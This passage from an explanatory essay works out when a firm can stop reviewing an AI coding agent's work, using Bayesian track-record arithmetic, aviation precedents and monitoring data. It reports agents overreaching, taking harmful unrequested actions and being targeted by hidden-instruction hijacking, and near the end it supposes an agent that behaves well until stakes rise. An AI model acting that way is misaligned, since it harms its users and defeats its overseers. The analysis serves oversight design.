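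In the simplest version, the assessor needs only one belief from before deployment, the probability *P* that the system has no dangerous fault at all. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have produced the clean record seen so far. The chance that the system gets through *k* times as much use again is then:

[*P* + (1 − *P*) × *x*¹⁺ᵏ] ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *x*]

Nobody knows *x*, so Bishop and colleagues use the value that gives the lowest answer, which makes their method a form of conservative Bayesian inference. If *P* is 90% and *k* is 5, that value is about 0.69 and the answer is 94%.

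The prior belief decides how far a clean record stretches:

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Further use allowed at 95% confidence, as a multiple of past use |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 93% | 10 |
| 95% | 100 |

An assessor who starts at 50% can extend operation by only a fifth at a time. In the last row, the assessor was already 95% confident before the first use, so the record adds almost nothing. Bishop and colleagues also conclude that confidence in a system over far more use than anyone has observed has to come mostly from what people believed beforehand.

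The horizon is an amount of use, so it passes faster as use grows. If *k* is 5 and a fixed fleet of self-driving vehicles has run for two months without a mishap, the horizon is ten more months. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the multiple in calendar time falls to √(*k* + 1) − 1, or about 1.45, so a year without a mishap gives a horizon of roughly another year and a half. Software can spread much faster than vehicles. If 100 customers use an agent for 60 days and the supplier then offers it to 10,000 similar customers, the horizon lasts three days instead of 300.

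Civil aviation may already work this way. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out that flight tests before certification might amount to about 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may make 100 million or more. The tests can't support a prediction over that many flights, but together with confidence in how engineers wrote and checked the software, they can support one for the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. By the time the fleet has grown, the record includes those six months of flights. This is a reconstruction of what certifiers do, and Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers whether they find it plausible.

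A cautious start is worthwhile even after a thorough approval, because the approval may be mistaken. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. A small doubt about the approval can account for most of the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) points out in slides that safe early operation under strict monitoring can reduce that doubt.

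### Twin-engine airliners

US rules kept airliners with two engines within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at their speed on one engine. In 1977 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first relaxed the limit, to 75 minutes on Caribbean routes, according to Chiles (2007). It later allowed longer diversions, but only for aircraft types that already had a record in ordinary service.

On 1 June 1994, 11 days before the Boeing 777's first flight, FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set out how Boeing could get approval for extended flights by meeting design and test requirements instead of first building up that service record. The 777 entered service on 7 June 1995, already approved for diversions of up to 180 minutes. Experience still counted afterwards. FAA's *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS)* (2000) established conditions for a limited extension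 to 207 minutes only after the aircraft had been flying passengers for more than four years.

The 777 is a precedent for granting autonomy on evidence gathered before deployment, but that evidence was unusually good. Engineers knew which failure they were worried about, could run engines on a test stand until parts wore out, and had years of data from earlier twin-engine aircraft. Nobody can yet test an AI agent that thoroughly for the failures that matter most.

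The form of the limit is perhaps more useful to an AI developer than the exemption. The limit restricts how long an aircraft may have to fly after something goes wrong. Suppose that each engine stops once in 50,000 hours. On a ten-hour flight, there is a 1 in 2,500 chance that one of the two engines stops. If the nearest airport is three hours away, there is about a 1 in 17,000 chance that the other engine also stops on the way there, so both stop on roughly one flight in 42 million, and halving the diversion time would halve that risk.

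An agent's owner can limit the same thing by controlling how much the agent can do between backups or checkpoints. The airliner calculation also assumes that the engines fail independently, but contaminated fuel or one mechanic's mistake on both engines could make them fail together. Two copies of the same model, one doing the work and the other checking it, are much more likely than two engines to share a fault.

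### What the firm should do with its coding agent

The hypothetical firm's 2,000 clean tasks aren't enough by themselves to justify dropping review, because the upper bound of 0.15% is 15 times the break-even rate. But the firm has options besides reviewing everything or nothing.

It could review a random sample. If it reviews a share *s* of tasks and the agent fails seriously with probability *p*, then:

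cost per task = $2 × *s* + $20,000 × *p* × (1 − *s*)

This is a straight line in *s*, so its lowest point is always at one of the two ends. A random sample is useful mainly for information, and it provides little about serious failures. If the agent made a serious mistake once in 1,000 tasks and engineers reviewed a tenth of its work, they would see one only once in 10,000 tasks, or about every ten weeks, though they would learn more about problems that happen more often.

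The firm could also choose which tasks to review based on what the agent can damage. A fifth of its tasks give the agent access to live systems. The table compares yearly costs for 50,000 tasks, counting only review and serious failures. The costs are based on the assumptions that serious failures happen only in tasks with live access, that engineers catch all of them in the tasks they review, and that the firm immediately notices any that get through. The last column uses the 12% chance of a flaw that the firm reached by starting from a 50% prior.

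| Policy | If the agent is sound | If it is flawed | With a 12% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Review a random tenth | $19,000 | $910,000 | $127,000 |
| Review nothing | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $130,000 |
| Review nothing until the first serious failure, then everything | $29,000 | $118,000 | $40,000 |
| Review only tasks with live access | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

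The fourth policy does surprisingly well. The earlier comparisons between reviewing and not reviewing treated the choice as fixed for the year, so a flawed agent would cost the firm $1 million. A firm that can change its mind after one failure loses about $20,000, which is the basic argument for a trial. The argument fails if the firm doesn't notice the damage quickly, since a mistake in a billing program may take months to surface, or if the same flaw affects many tasks on the same day.

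Reviewing only the live tasks is even cheaper and doesn't depend on noticing damage quickly. The agent will make mistakes in the other 40,000 tasks, but people can undo them. If undoing one costs $200, the break-even rate for those tasks is 1 in 100. Suppose engineers had to correct four such mistakes in the 1,600 tasks without live access. The 95% upper bound on the mistake rate is then 0.57%, which is below break-even, so the existing record is long enough to justify skipping review of reversible work. At the observed rate, the mistakes would cost about $20,000 a year, while the review they replace costs $80,000.

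The firm should stop reviewing those tasks now and keep reviewing the live ones. Many companies already divide work roughly this way. Fortune (2025) reports a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, sponsored by two technology vendors, in which 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers were about making agents' actions bounded, observable or reversible.

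Permissions have to enforce the limits on an agent's access, since the agent's own judgement about what is safe is one of the things in doubt. If the agent could find a password for the live database in a configuration file, a task meant to run without live access could still do $20,000 of damage. A task is also reversible only until its results spread. An engineer can undo a wrong line of code in seconds, but not the invoices that the code has already sent.

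The agent has only 400 clean results on live tasks. Suppose the firm starts 50% confident that the agent fails on no more than one live task in 100,000. By the conservative method, the firm needs about 3,100 clean live tasks before the highest expected failure rate falls below break-even. The remaining 2,700 would take about 14 weeks and cost $5,400 to review. A firm that starts at 10% needs about 12,200, and the remaining 11,800 would take about 14 months. Neither firm needs to hurry, because reviewing the live tasks costs $20,000 a year, the same as one serious failure.

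Confidence bootstrapping would be stricter. If the firm wanted 95% confidence of no serious failure, 2,000 clean tasks and a 50% prior would allow only about 400 more tasks, or two days' work. Even with a longer clean record, the firm could never allow more than about 5,100 further tasks at a time, because even a sound agent has a 5% chance of a serious failure in that many tasks. That standard suits failures that must not happen, but this firm can absorb one that costs $20,000.

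### Letting software do the reviewing

An automatic check could take over some of the engineers' work. Auto mode uses a second model to judge risky actions before Claude Code carries them out. It lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a check, since developers can review and undo those edits. When Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be about 8% to 30%. The early version also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

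If the firm used such a check instead of its engineers, and the check missed 17% of serious failures, the expected rate would fall from 1.3 to about 0.2 per 10,000 tasks, well below break-even. But the check screens for dangerous commands, so it wouldn't catch a billing program that rounds in the wrong direction.

Anthropic also reports that independent testers made 720 attempts to hijack agents in auto mode with hidden instructions, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the attacks' success rate is 0.42%. However, the testers used 72 scenarios ten times each, and if the ten attempts in a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the bound could be as high as 4%. The attacks were also designed against an older model. Separately, harmful actions that nobody had asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Both figures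 come from sessions that a safety system had already flagged, and users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, which is the same line that the firm's costs suggest.

### When to restart the count

The firm should decide beforehand which changes end the agent's record:

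| Change | What to do with the record |
|---|---|
| New model, or an update from the supplier | Start a new count |
| New tool or wider permissions | Start a new count for tasks that could use them |
| New kind of work | Start a new count for that work and keep the old one for the rest |
| Edited instructions or memory files | Replay a sample of old tasks, and restart if the agent acts differently |
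| Many more agents at once, or agents that can contact one another | Start a new count |
| New reviewer or automatic grader | Keep the count, but have old and new judge some of the same tasks |

A repair after a serious failure also creates a new system. If the firm drops the failure from the record because someone has fixed it, the firm can't keep all the earlier successes.

Companies change models often enough for this to matter. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system within the past year. Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost none.

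At the hypothetical firm, collecting 3,100 live tasks takes nearly four months. If its supplier replaced the model every three months, the firm would never finish collecting them, and live tasks would always need review. Under the rule of three, the firm would need a clean record of 30,000 tasks with one model, or seven months of all the agent's work. A firm that can choose its model should therefore treat the loss of its track record as a drawback of upgrading. It could also keep the old model on live tasks while the new one builds a record on reversible ones.

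An assessor who starts a new count can still use the old record. In an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the assessor is 90% confident that a car will be no worse in a new setting than in the old one. After 200 clean runs in the new setting, confidence in the claim is 84.4% without the old record and about 89.9% with 1,000 clean runs from the old setting. Old runs beyond that add hardly anything, as in the earlier calculation for a new version of a car.

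### Autonomy certificates

A firm that hires an agent from a supplier can't inspect most of the evidence itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which grades autonomy by the user's role, proposes *autonomy certificates* as one remedy. A third party would assess an agent and state the highest level at which it may operate in a given setting. Customers could then compare agents, and one agent could check another's certificate before working with it.

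A useful certificate would have to state everything that limits a track record: the model version, the tools and permissions, the kinds of task, the failures assessors counted, and the exposure. It would also need an expiry date or a list of changes that cancel it. A certificate that named only the product would have the same defect as a log that mixes several versions.

The levels describe what the user is supposed to do, which may differ from what the user actually does. An "approver" who accepts 97% of requests without reading them is supervising about as much as an "observer", the role at the highest level of autonomy. Anthropic argues that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises, so tests before deployment can't fully describe it. It also opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, arguing that they would cause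 friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its experiment with planted commands supports the point. When Wu and colleagues tried out a question based on the five roles, participants found the options hard to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a simple scale. Customers might have similar trouble with a certificate.

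An alternative is to certify limits that someone can verify without relying on the user, such as which systems the agent can reach, how much it can spend, and whether its owner can undo what it does. Such a certificate would indicate how bad a failure could be more than how good the agent is.

### The price of going slowly

While an agent waits at a lower stage, people lose the work it could have done. For a coding agent the loss is mostly money, but when a machine is safer than the people it would replace, the delay can lead to deaths. Waymo's figures imply about three more vehicles in injury crashes for every million miles driven by people instead of its cars. If those figures held on the new roads, a regulator who held back 10 million miles of Waymo driving to gather evidence would be accepting about 31 more vehicles in injury crashes.

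Anthropic thinks that people already give agents less autonomy than the models could handle. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, whereas 99.9% of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures measure different things. METR's estimate also doesn't show whether the failed attempts end in a harmless error or a deleted database, which the firm needs to know before it stops reviewing the agent's work.

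A deeper objection to granting autonomy in stages is that the stages may not expose the worst failures. A stage of 10,000 tasks has only a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that happens once in 10 million tasks. An agent that behaves well until enough is at stake would pass every stage, and each pass would move it closer to the high-stakes work where it would misbehave.

Stages can't fix this by gathering more evidence of the same kind, but they do limit damage. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, whatever its reasons. Anthropic's engineers argue similarly for auto mode that the defence against a dangerous action is to block it, whether the agent is overeager, mistaken, hijacked or pursuing a goal of its own. A firm can also keep the stakes of each step small. In Sobel's model, a hostile adviser gives good advice as long as continued trust is worth more to it than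 one betrayal. The firm would never learn the agent's motives this way, but it would get useful work.

This defence holds only if the firm can bear the worst outcome at each stage. A limit of $20,000 a task doesn't protect the firm if 500 copies of the agent make the same mistake in one afternoon, so it also needs a limit on the total. For some permissions, such as deleting backups or switching off monitoring, the worst outcome is intolerable, and a clean record on smaller matters can't justify granting them. The firm can leave those powers with its engineers permanently, since few of its 50,000 tasks a year would need them.
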